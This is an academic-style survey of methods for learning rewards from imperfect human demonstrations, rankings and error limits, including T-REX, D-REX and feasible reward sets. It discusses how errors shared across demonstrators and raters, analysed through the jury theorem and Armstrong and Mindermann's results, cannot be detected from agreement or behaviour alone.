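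All of these methods measure skill as agreement with the answer the group is converging on. This works well when people err independently and the errors are in the minority. The methods can then pick out two good voters among five or one good demonstrator among ten. The measure fails when the better-informed person is the one who disagrees. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that annotators with valid minority views may receive low ability scores. In the snow-covered park, suppose one visitor in five remembers the flower bed and most of the questions concern routes across it. The four who have forgotten it will agree with one another and earn high scores. The fifth will look reliably wrong, and a method that allows negative trust will treat each of that visitor's detours as further evidence that people prefer to walk straight across.

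## Learning from stated limits on error or from rankings

The methods in the previous section, including the one by Beliaev and Pedarsani, estimate each person's skill from the demonstrators' choices. Other methods instead use extra information about quality, either a ranking of attempts or a limit on how much worse a person does than the best possible. With that information, a learner can sometimes work out what people want even when all of them perform badly. But whoever supplies it may make the same mistakes as the demonstrators.

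### Fitting a reward function to a ranking

Suppose three park visitors all avoid the flower bed but wander on the way, reaching the gate in 10, 8 and 6 steps. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward function that would make these walks sensible, and might infer that visitors enjoy strolling. If somebody ranks the 6-step walk best and the 10-step walk worst, a reward function that penalises each step is a better explanation. A learner that maximises this reward would go round the bed in 4 steps, which none of the visitors managed.

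*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, an algorithm based on this idea. T-REX trains a neural network to assign rewards to states so that higher-ranked attempts have higher total rewards. It does this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the ranking, with each attempt's total reward as its score. A standard RL algorithm then optimises the learned reward. The all-zero reward function, which fits any demonstration, can't explain a ranking because it gives every attempt the same total.

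Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they ranked 12 attempts by partly trained programs according to true score. In the best of three training runs, T-REX beat the best of these attempts in seven games and more than doubled that attempt's score in four. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best attempt. It scored nothing in Hero, where the best attempt had earned 13,235. In Pong it learned to prefer long games without a clear winner.

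True scores are rarely available when the reward function is unknown, so Brown and colleagues also tried other ways of getting a ranking. Crowd workers watched pairs of videos and put between 63% and 88% of the pairs in the right order. With their rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For simulated robots, the researchers ranked a learning program's attempts from earliest to latest, assuming that it improved with practice. This usually worked about as well as the true ranking. In one robot task, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order, but these errors were random swaps with no consistent bias.

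*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for anyone to rank the attempts. Its algorithm, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then replaces some of the policy's actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting attempts from least to most random, on the assumption that more randomness makes behaviour worse, and gives the ranking to T-REX. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs.

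They also proved that a learner is certain to beat the demonstrators if their average total reward falls short of the optimum by more than

D + 2e / (1 − γ),

where e is the largest error in the learned reward of any state, and D measures how far the learned policy's feature totals are from those of an optimal policy. If γ is 0.95 and e is 0.01, the second term is 0.4. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, but the guarantee needs the learned reward to be accurate in every state, including any where all the demonstrators go wrong.

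### When the ranking contains the same mistake

None of the three wandering visitors crossed the flower bed, so the ranking of their walks contains no information about flowers. A learner that has learned that fewer steps are better might well cut straight across. Adding a straight walk across the bed and a 4-step detour to the ranking would prevent this if the person ranking them knew about the flowers and put the detour first. If snow has hidden the flowers from that person too, the straight walk will come first. A reward function that fits this order must set the penalty for trampling below the 2 steps saved. The learner then has a reason to cross any flower bed when doing so saves 2 steps, even in parks that no visitor has entered. A learner that only imitated the visitors would not have this general rule.

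D-REX can go wrong in the same way without anyone ranking the walks. Let q be the chance that the copied policy takes the right action, m the number of actions, and η the share of actions that D-REX replaces with random ones. If one action is right in each state, the share of wrong actions is

(1 − q)(1 − η) + η(1 − 1/m).

With four actions and q = 60%, the share of wrong actions rises from 40% without noise to 75% when every action is random, so the ranking is correct. Brown and colleagues assume that q is the same in every state. But if every visitor who reaches the flower bed steps onto it, q is 0 there, and noise lowers the share of wrong actions from 100% to 75%. On that decision, D-REX would rank walks that avoid the flowers by accident below those that always trample them. In the nine test tasks, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026),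 which presents a method for demonstrators of mixed skill, cautions that this may not happen in more complex settings.

A simpler form of ranking divides attempts into successes and failures. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extended maximum causal entropy IRL so that the learner matches the feature totals of the successes and moves away from those of the failures. Failures are hard to interpret because an attempt may go wrong in only one respect. In one simulation, the failed attempts reached the target but hit a moving obstacle. The method still learned better than IRL from successes alone, because the successes outweighed the failures on the features they shared.

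Shiarlis and colleagues also used 47 recordings of an expert steering a robot politely past people, and 59 simulator recordings in which the operator deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. They didn't know the true reward function, so they fitted one to each set and used the two fitted functions to generate new demonstrations. On these, their method again did better than IRL from successes alone. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, later trained an agent with rewards based on how much its behaviour differed from past failures. All these methods depend on somebody recognising the failures, and if snow covered the flower bed, nobody would think to label a walk across it as a failure.

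### Keeping every reward function that fits

Instead of a ranking, an observer can use a limit on how far each person falls short of optimal behavior. The observer can then keep every reward function compatible with these limits, and these functions make up the feasible reward set.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe a person's behaviour by its occupancy d, which is the share of time they spend taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is r·d, the sum of each reward multiplied by its share of time. The shortfall is the difference between this and the best possible average:

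S(r, d) = max over d′ of r·d′ − r·d.

If εₖ is the limit on demonstrator k's shortfall, the feasible reward set is

{ r : S(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k }.

Doubling all the rewards would double every shortfall, so the limits are meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all combinations of state and action.

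For a single choice between options A, B and C, each possible reward function is a point in a triangle. At each corner, one option has all the reward, and at the centre the three are equally good. Suppose the true rewards are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. One demonstrator chooses A and B equally often, and another chooses A and C equally often. Both earn 0.4 on average, which is 0.2 less than always choosing A would earn, so let both limits on error be 0.2.

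| Rewards for A, B and C | Shortfall of the A/B demonstrator | Shortfall of the A/C demonstrator | In the feasible set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 (true) | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Each limit excludes the reward functions that lie beyond straight lines drawn across the triangle. The A/B demonstrator's limit leaves a strip that runs from around the middle of the edge between A and B towards C but stops short of it. The A/C demonstrator's limit leaves a similar strip that runs from the edge between A and C towards B. Each strip covers 37% of the triangle. Using both limits leaves only the overlap, which covers 21% and still includes some reward functions that make A the worst option.

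### Adding imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one

In the park, an optimal visitor's detour showed only that the penalty for trampling flowers was at least 2. Suppose another visitor walks straight across, and the observer knows that this walk is at most 3 points worse than the best one. With a penalty of f, the straight walk is worth 8 − f and the detour 6. The difference, f − 2, is at most 3, so the penalty is between 2 and 5.

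Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this combination of one optimal demonstrator and several imperfect ones. They prove that an imperfect demonstrator adds information only through actions that the optimal one doesn't take. Someone who behaves exactly like the optimal demonstrator adds nothing, and neither does someone whose stated limit on error is too loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, for example, the discounted total reward can't exceed 10, so a limit of 10 excludes nothing. The most useful imperfect demonstrator behaves very differently from the optimal one but does almost as well. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating the feasible set accurately takes more data with imperfect demonstrators than with the optimal one alone.

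### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the feasible set, because each one adds a condition. Kim and colleagues prove that the set becomes strictly smaller if the new demonstrator spends a share α of their time on state-action combinations that nobody has tried, and has an error limit below α divided by the number of combinations already tried. In the three-option example, the A/B demonstrator has tried two options, and the A/C demonstrator spends half their time on a new one. The A/C demonstrator's limit must therefore be below 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, so a limit of 0.2 meets the condition.

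The proof uses a reward function that treats everything tried so far as equally good and everything else as worthless. In the example, it assigns 0.5 each to A and B and 0 to C. This fits the A/B demonstrator perfectly but leaves the A/C demonstrator 0.25 short, so the new limit rules out this reward function. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition. A new demonstrator rules out at least one reward function exactly when their limit is below the largest shortfall they would have under any reward function still in the set.

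A smaller set helps only if optimizing the reward functions left in it leads to the right behaviour. Kim and colleagues measure this with the gap, which is the most that truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best score under any reward function in the set. In the example, the worst remaining function gives A 0.07 and the other options 0.47 each, so the gap is 0.4.

They prove two upper limits on the gap, both assuming that the feasible set contains the true reward function. The first applies when a demonstrator, or a weighted average of several, behaves almost optimally:

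gap ≤ (distance from optimal behaviour) + ε,

where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies, and ε is the demonstrator's limit or the weighted average of several. For someone who chooses A 95% of the time and has a limit of 0.05, the distance is 0.1 and the gap is at most 0.15. For the original pair, the bound is 1.2, which is no help because a gap can never exceed 1.

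The second bound replaces closeness with coverage. The gap is at most δ if, for every reward function r̃ under which optimal behaviour falls short by more than δ, some demonstrator's limit rules out r̃. To show that a limit does this, Kim and colleagues use a reference reward function r′ under which the optimal behaviour d* really is optimal. Demonstrator k's shortfall under r̃ is then

S(r̃, dₖ) = S(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) + S(r′, dₖ).

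The first term is above δ. The theorem requires the second to be positive and the third to be at least εₖ − δ, so the total exceeds εₖ and r̃ drops out of the set. The requirement on the third term means that the limit must be nearly exact, so a true but very cautious limit doesn't satisfy it when δ is small.

Coverage can't fully replace good demonstrators, though. In the three-option example, blending 20% of a reward function that gives everything to B with 80% of the constant one cuts every shortfall to a fifth of its former size, so none is above 0.2. The blend therefore satisfies any limit of 0.2 or more, even though it makes B the best option and leaves A 0.2 short. No matter how many demonstrators there are, the gap can't fall below their smallest limit.

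### Comparison with other estimators

Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which the first bound can be made as small as desired while other methods remain badly wrong. In the case for maximum-entropy IRL, one demonstrator chooses the better of two options 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. Several others always choose the worse option and have a limit of 1. No shortfall can exceed 1, so only the good demonstrator affects the feasible set, and the gap is at most 0.03. But maximum-entropy IRL fits everyone's choices. With a precision of 3 for the good demonstrator and 1 for each of the others, seven bad demonstrators are enough to make it rate the worse option at least 0.5 higher. Making the good demonstrator better doesn't prevent this error if there are enough bad ones.

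This result depends on how the rival method uses the limits. The method fixes each person's precision in advance and gives a positive value even to people who may be as bad as possible. Setting their precision to zero would solve the problem.

The argument against ranking methods also rests on a narrow example. One demonstrator always chooses the best option, two usually choose a middling one and a fourth always chooses the worst. The data include comparisons in which each of the first three beats the fourth, but none between the best demonstrator and the middling ones. The middling option is on the winning side more often than the best one, so T-REX fits a reward function that assigns it all the reward. Adding the two missing comparisons would put the best option first. The example therefore shows only that T-REX can fail when the ranking is incomplete.

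In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues used a grid of 20 × 20 squares with 20 portals that move a traveller from one square to another. Each simulated demonstrator took the best route it could using the portals it knew. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table shows how far truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best possible reward under the inferred reward function, averaged over 20 maps.

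| | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second version, the feasible-set method combined what the demonstrators knew, while maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved. The measure has a weakness, because a constant reward function would get a perfect score of 0. Kim and colleagues avoid this by picking the reward function in the feasible set that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a deliberately poor baseline, such as random actions.

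They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer called the right tools, such as "add" or "divide", in the right order. Each of five simulated demonstrators could name only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training with the feasible-set method, the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy training averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. Part of the advantage may come from the feasible-set method's baseline, an answer with "unknown" at every step, which gave it an example of the error that all the demonstrators made. Maximum-entropy training didn't have this example.

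In both experiments, each portal or tool was known to at least one demonstrator in the full group, so no error was common to everyone. The researchers also set every limit to 0.1 instead of working out how far each demonstrator could fall short. The experiments therefore show that the method can combine scattered knowledge, but they don't test what happens when the limits are wrong.

### When the limits are too small

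Even one limit that is too small can remove the true reward function from the set, because a reward function has to satisfy every limit. A limit that is too large only leaves more reward functions in the set. In a method that fits everyone's choices together, accurate data from other people can outweigh one misjudged person, but here they can't restore what that person's limit has removed. If there are 20 limits and each has an independent 95% chance of being high enough, the chance that all of them are is only 36%. Adding demonstrators therefore makes the set smaller and more likely to exclude the true reward function.

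A shared bias can make all the limits too small together. Suppose snow hides the flower bed, and the person who sets the limits has forgotten it too. That person values the straight walk at 8 and the detour at 6, so they set a limit of 0 for visitors who walk straight across and 2 for those who go round. If trampling the flowers has a penalty of f, the straight walk is really worth 8 − f. The first limit then requires f to be at most 2, and the second requires it to be at least 0. The true penalty of 4 is outside this range, but the two limits are compatible, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

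An empty feasible set would show that some limits were mistaken, but the set can't be empty here, because every limit was worked out from the same mistaken reward function, which therefore satisfies them all. In Kim and colleagues' version, limits alone can never empty the set, because every demonstrator is optimal under a constant reward function. They also allow conditions of the form "this demonstrator beats that one by at least so much", which a constant function doesn't satisfy. These could expose a conflict, but not if they too come from the person who forgot the flowers.

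Looser limits would make the true reward function possible again. If the limit for visitors who walk straight across were 2 instead of 0, the penalty could be anywhere from 0 to 4. But walking across is best when the penalty is below 2 and going round is best when it is above 2, so the observer would no longer know which to recommend. Choosing a limit that is loose enough but still informative requires some idea of how large the bias is.

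Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the limits when these are unknown, and they warn that reward learning can inherit demonstrators' systematic errors. They advise starting with mild limits and tightening them gradually while checking performance on validation data. If those data come from visitors who have also forgotten the flowers, performance could keep improving after the limits have excluded the true reward function.

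## Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

The people who give demonstrations, rank them and set limits on their errors can all make the same mistake. Consulting more people may help, because one person's errors can cancel another's, but how well this works depends on whether the errors have a common cause. Majority voting is the simplest setting that shows why.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose that an odd number n of people vote, that each is right with the same probability p above ½, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

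P(majority right) = Σ [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where k is the number of people who are right. Condorcet's jury theorem is that this probability rises with n and approaches 1. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles ever closer to p, and because p is above ½, the correct side wins.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 independent voters are each right just 51% of the time, the majority will be wrong about once in eight billion votes. No real electorate is that reliable, and they blame the assumption of independence for the unrealistic result. The log-odds weights for voters of unequal skill depend on the same assumption.

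People's errors can be correlated even if they don't influence each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The economists never communicate, but they all read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same mistake. A theory they all learned, or weather that gives them all headaches, could have the same effect. Krishna Ladha had shown in papers from 1992 onwards that common causes like these typically produce correlated votes. Kaniovski (2008) proved, for groups whose members are equally skilled, that positive correlation makes the majority less accurate, and that adding members to such a group can lower its accuracy before raising it.

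Raters who compare chatbot answers also follow the same instructions, see the same screens and often work the same hours. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions change how a rater judges during a session, and that the resulting distortions persist through reward modelling and later training. If a long shift makes everyone prefer answers that are quick to read, hiring more raters for the same shift won't remove that bias.

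### A majority that stops improving

Suppose each person is right with probability 0.8 on 80% of questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%, which are misleading. Overall, each person is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the time. On any one question, people's errors are independent.

| Size of group | Majority right on ordinary questions | Majority right on misleading questions | Majority right overall |
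|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 76% |
| 13 | 99% | 6% | 81% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

If the errors were fully independent, a majority of 101 people who are each right 70% of the time would almost never be wrong. Here the majority is wrong on one question in five. Adding a million voters wouldn't change that, because it would only make the majority more certain to be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones.

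Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of the jury theorem that allows for this. They assume that errors are independent once the question and all the common causes are fixed. They also assume that easy questions are at least as common as hard ones, meaning that for any positive x, an accuracy of ½ + x is at least as common as an accuracy of ½ − x. Under these assumptions, larger groups are at least as accurate as smaller ones. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which people are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time. The example above breaks the second assumption, because an accuracy of 30% occurs on a fifth of questions and an accuracy of 70% never does. This is why the majority gets slightly worse once the group has more than 13 members.

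The decline can be much steeper. In one of their examples, people are right 99% of the time on half the questions and 49% of the time on the rest. A single person is right 74% of the time overall, but a majority of 10,001 people is right only 51% of the time, because the slight tendency to err that people share on the harder half makes the majority almost certain to be wrong there.

In a very large group, whether the majority is right depends only on whether people's accuracy is above or below 50%. Improving everyone's accuracy on the misleading questions from 30% to 45% would not make the majority right more often, but a further improvement to 55% would make it right on almost every one.

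The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why describing each question in more detail does not rescue the original theorem. Errors are independent only if the description includes all their common causes, such as a witness who seems honest but is lying. But once it does, most people will be wrong in some of the situations described. The theorem assumes both that errors are independent and that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and these assumptions are almost never plausible together, though each is plausible on its own.

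An observer who has only the votes can't easily tell which questions are misleading. In a large group, the ordinary questions split people 80–20 and the misleading ones split them 70–30. The smaller majorities help only an observer who already knows how the questions work, because a 70–30 split could also come from a harder question that 70% of people get right. Shared errors also make people look more skilled than they are, because scoring everyone against the majority counts each shared error as a correct answer. The average score is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 78%, although people are right only 70% of the time.

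### The same problem with rewards

For reward functions, the problem doesn't depend on how many questions are misleading. In the model used by Beliaev and Pedarsani, each person acts on the shared reward function plus a personal deviation,

rᵢ = r + εᵢ,

Take any other function c, add it to r and subtract it from every εᵢ:

rᵢ = (r + c) + (εᵢ − c).

Each person's rᵢ is the same as before, so the model predicts the same choices. The data therefore can't distinguish r from r + c. The function c is harmful because it can differ between options. If it added the same amount to every option, it would not affect anyone's decisions.

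Something other than the data has to choose between them, and in Beliaev and Pedarsani's method this is the penalty on large deviations.

Suppose each extra paragraph in a chatbot's answer is worth 2 points to readers. Three raters overvalue length and choose as if a paragraph were worth 3, 4 and 5 points. Their choices fit any shared weight, as long as each rater's deviation from it makes up the difference. A shared weight of 2 with deviations of 1, 2 and 3 fits as well as a shared weight of 4 with deviations of −1, 0 and 1.

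| Shared weight | Deviations of the three raters | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 1, 2, 3 | 14 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 5 |
| 4 | −1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 5 | −2, −1, 0 | 5 |

A method that keeps deviations small returns 4, the average of the three perceived weights. The individual biases of −1, 0 and 1 cancel out, but the shared bias of 2 remains. The method also makes the second rater appear unbiased, and makes the first rater, who is closest to the truth, appear as biased as the third, who is furthest from it.

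More raters make matters worse. For n raters whose perceived weights average 4, the sum of squared deviations from a shared weight θ is

(sum of squared deviations from 4) + n(4 − θ)².

With three raters, the loss is 12 higher for the true weight of 2 than for a weight of 4. With 300 raters divided equally among the three perceived weights, it is 1,200 higher.

Prior knowledge about the true weight helps only if the model allows for a shared bias. Suppose the observer adds a penalty of (θ − 2)² because an earlier study put the weight at 2. This counts as much as one extra rater, so the estimate falls to 3.5 with three raters but only to 3.99 with 300. An observer who treats the shared bias as a separate unknown gets an estimate that better reflects the uncertainty. If the prior estimate of the true weight is 3, give or take 1, and that of the shared bias is 0, give or take 1, then unlimited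 data yield an estimate of 3.5, give or take 0.7. Uncertainty remains because the data determine only the sum of the true weight and the shared bias, not how to divide it between them.

The ambiguity about direction in TriTrust, which learns negative trust values, was easier to resolve because there were only two candidates, a reward function and its opposite. Here there is a candidate for every possible c.

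### When the deviations are centred on the truth

The outlook is better if an observer can assume that there is no shared bias. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study demonstrators whose rewards are weighted sums of features. Each teacher i has weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where w* is the true set of weights and the deviations ηᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution. Each teacher behaves optimally for their own weights. To justify the assumption, they borrow an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Competent speakers know the grammar of their language but make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and people may likewise share a set of moral rules that they apply imperfectly.

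They prove two encouraging results. The first bounds how much data an IRL algorithm that matches feature totals needs to earn about as much true reward as the average teacher. The bound is conservative and can require very many teachers. For example, with 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and total rewards of up to 32, about 266,000 teachers are enough to come within 1 point of the average teacher with 95% probability. The second is that the average teacher is close to optimal if the deviations are small. If the deviations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected shortfall is at most proportional to σ times the number of features.

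This shortfall doesn't disappear as the number of teachers grows, and they show that sometimes no method can reduce it. For example, three restaurants might each have a score for food quality and a score for cheapness.

| | Quality | Cheapness | True value (both weights are 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First restaurant | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second restaurant | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Third restaurant | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

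The first restaurant is the best, but only people who give the two features similar weights will choose it. Anyone who overestimates quality enough will choose the second, and anyone who overestimates cheapness enough will choose the third. If people's weights deviate far from the true ones, the best restaurant may be the least popular. Noothigattu and colleagues adjust such an example so that exactly a third of the teachers choose each option. They then add more features and find a different set of true weights that makes another option the best but still splits the teachers into thirds. An observer with infinitely many teachers would see the same thirds in both cases and couldn't tell which option to recommend. In such cases, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than copying a randomly chosen teacher.

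In other cases the best option can be identified even though it is unpopular. For problems with a single decision, such as the choice of restaurant, Noothigattu and colleagues designed an algorithm that looks for weights that make the predicted shares of choices match the observed ones. They tested it with 500 simulated teachers on examples like the one above, varying how well the specialised options scored on their weak feature. In a wide range of these examples, the algorithm found the best option every time even though one of the specialised options was the most popular.

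The algorithm succeeds because it assumes that the deviations follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If all the teachers overestimate the importance of quality by 1.5, they make exactly the choices that unbiased teachers would make if the true weights were 2.5 and 1. The algorithm would return those weights, value the second restaurant at 4.5 and the first at 3.5, and recommend the second. Noothigattu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that learning from people whose values aren't centred on a reasonable moral system may lead to undesirable behaviour.

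### Why accuracy is a poor guide to bias

When an observer averages n people's estimates of a quantity, the expected squared error is

(shared bias)² + (variance of individual errors) / n.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose that raters in one group are unbiased with a standard deviation of 2, while those in another have a standard deviation of 1 and a shared bias of 1. A single rater from the second group is better, with an expected squared error of 2 instead of 4. But averaging five raters from the first group reduces the error to 0.8, while the second group's error stays above 1 however many raters are averaged. Testing raters one at a time would therefore favor the second group, even though averaging five raters from the first is more accurate.

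In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) show how this can distort a scientific conclusion. They simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug, using the records of 10,000 patients. The true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. Three simulated annotators read the records and marked which patients had had a reaction.

| Annotator | Type of error | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
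|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverses 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of reactions to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of reactions to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators distorted the result more than the least accurate one, and in opposite directions. Annotator 2 made the drug look much safer than it was. The estimates from annotators 1 and 3 were off by similar amounts, 0.38 and 0.43. Random errors also distort the result, because they pull the estimated effect towards zero.

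The difference grows when several annotators read each record. With five annotators like the first, whose errors are independent, the majority label would be right 97% of the time. For annotators like the second, the benefit depends on whether their bias is shared, meaning that it leads them to miss the same reactions. If each misses a random 25% of the reactions to the new drug, a majority of five misses only about 10%. If they all miss the same 25%, perhaps because doctors describe those reactions in unfamiliar words, the majority misses 25% too.

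A reward model is vulnerable in the same way. If raters' mistakes tend to favour long answers, length corresponds to the new drug, and the model will learn the wrong weight for length even if the raters choose correctly in most comparisons.

Yang and Wang also reanalysed a real trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils. Human graders' scores for the pupils' essays gave an estimated effect of 0.44. When eight language models graded the essays instead, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73) gave a fairly low estimate, while the one with the highest estimate had a correlation of only 0.65. All eight estimates were below the human graders' figure, so averaging them wouldn't have closed the gap. The agreement among the models doesn't show whether they or the human graders were closer to the truth.

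### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In all these cases, an observer who knew the shared bias could correct the error. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal a bias, even in a single person.

Their proof treats a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. The pair fits the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π and reward function R, some planner p makes the pair fit, because p can simply output π whatever reward function it is given.

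This problem differs from the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, which an observer can reduce by watching an optimal person in many different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and co-authors about learners that receive corrupted rewards. They show that whatever a machine does to help the person, there is some possible reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

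Theorems of this type usually lose their force once the observer prefers simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help here, using three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour. Here is how each explains a visitor who walks straight across the snow-covered flower bed.

| Explanation | What the visitor values | How the visitor plans | What a helpful machine would do |
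|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every reward is 0 | Always takes this walk, whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Greedy | Each step actually taken is worth 1 and any other step 0 | Picks the step with the highest immediate reward | Keep the visitor on the same route |
| Anti-greedy | Each step actually taken is worth −1 and any other step 0 | Picks the step with the lowest immediate reward | Keep the visitor off that route |

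A sensible explanation is that the visitor dislikes trampling flowers, plans well and doesn't know the flowers are there. All four explanations predict the same walk.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare explanations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given any explanation that fits, a program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little code. Turning the policy into one of the degenerate explanations takes only a little more. The degenerate explanations are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest explanation that fits. The result still holds for the indifferent explanation when the measure of complexity includes running time, and it extends to the other two under an additional assumption.

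They prove a similar result about opposites. If a pair (p, R) fits a person's behavior, so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the reverse of R and the planner reverses whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel and add almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The other half of the argument is the conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a sensible explanation must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Irrelevant numbers, for example, influence how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about rationality also vary between cultures and individuals, and even one person's view of their own values can change with the order of the questions.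 An explanation that fits these judgments must contain information that the behaviour does not. They also note that thinkers have sought a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

These points show that the sensible explanation is complex, but not that a shorter one exists. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might contain something like real human values and biases. If so, a preference for simpler explanations would favour the sensible one, perhaps strongly. A common rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so degenerate explanations that were 20 bits longer than the sensible one would be about a million times less likely. Nobody knows which kind of explanation is shorter, or by how much.

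The same construction works in physics. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with an instruction to produce the list of everything that happens, and few people would distrust simple laws because of this. The comparison is limited, because two theories that make the same predictions are equally good for someone who only wants predictions. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction: we can describe someone as having beliefs and goals in order to predict what they will do, but we assign preferences to them in order to satisfy those preferences. The three degenerate explanations all predict the visitor's walk perfectly, but each implies a different way to help.

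### How much has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. They suggest looking for a minimal set of normative assumptions that would make it possible to infer the rest from data. Ruling out each of the three degenerate explanations would not be enough, because an observer could combine them, for example by treating the visitor as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

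Agreement about what counts as an error can reflect a shared bias, just as agreement about anything else can. A machine therefore can't rule out such a bias by relying on the assumptions people already share when they judge one another's errors, although these are an obvious place to start because people could supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases, and many well-known biases were discovered only recently. Before then, most observers presumably would not have recognised the resulting choices as errors.

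Another possibility is to observe the calculation in the person's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob, an opponent who has been playing very confidently. Only one of Bob's 990 possible hands could beat hers. Alice may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it differs. Someone who could read that calculation might be able to tell what she wants, provided they knew what each part of it stood for, which is hard to work out for a human brain. In practice, people would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that also requires assumptions about how she plans.

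*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares two assumptions about an agent that is still learning how to act. If an observer assumes only that the agent's average loss from its mistakes eventually vanishes, the observer can in general learn no more than the agent's preferred action in each state. If the observer assumes that the agent follows the Boltzmann model, the agent's less preferred actions are informative too, and the observer can estimate the whole reward function with a guaranteed accuracy that depends on how often the agent visits each state. This stronger assumption may be false of people, however, because an agent that follows the Boltzmann model exactly must know the value of every action perfectly and err only in choosing between them.

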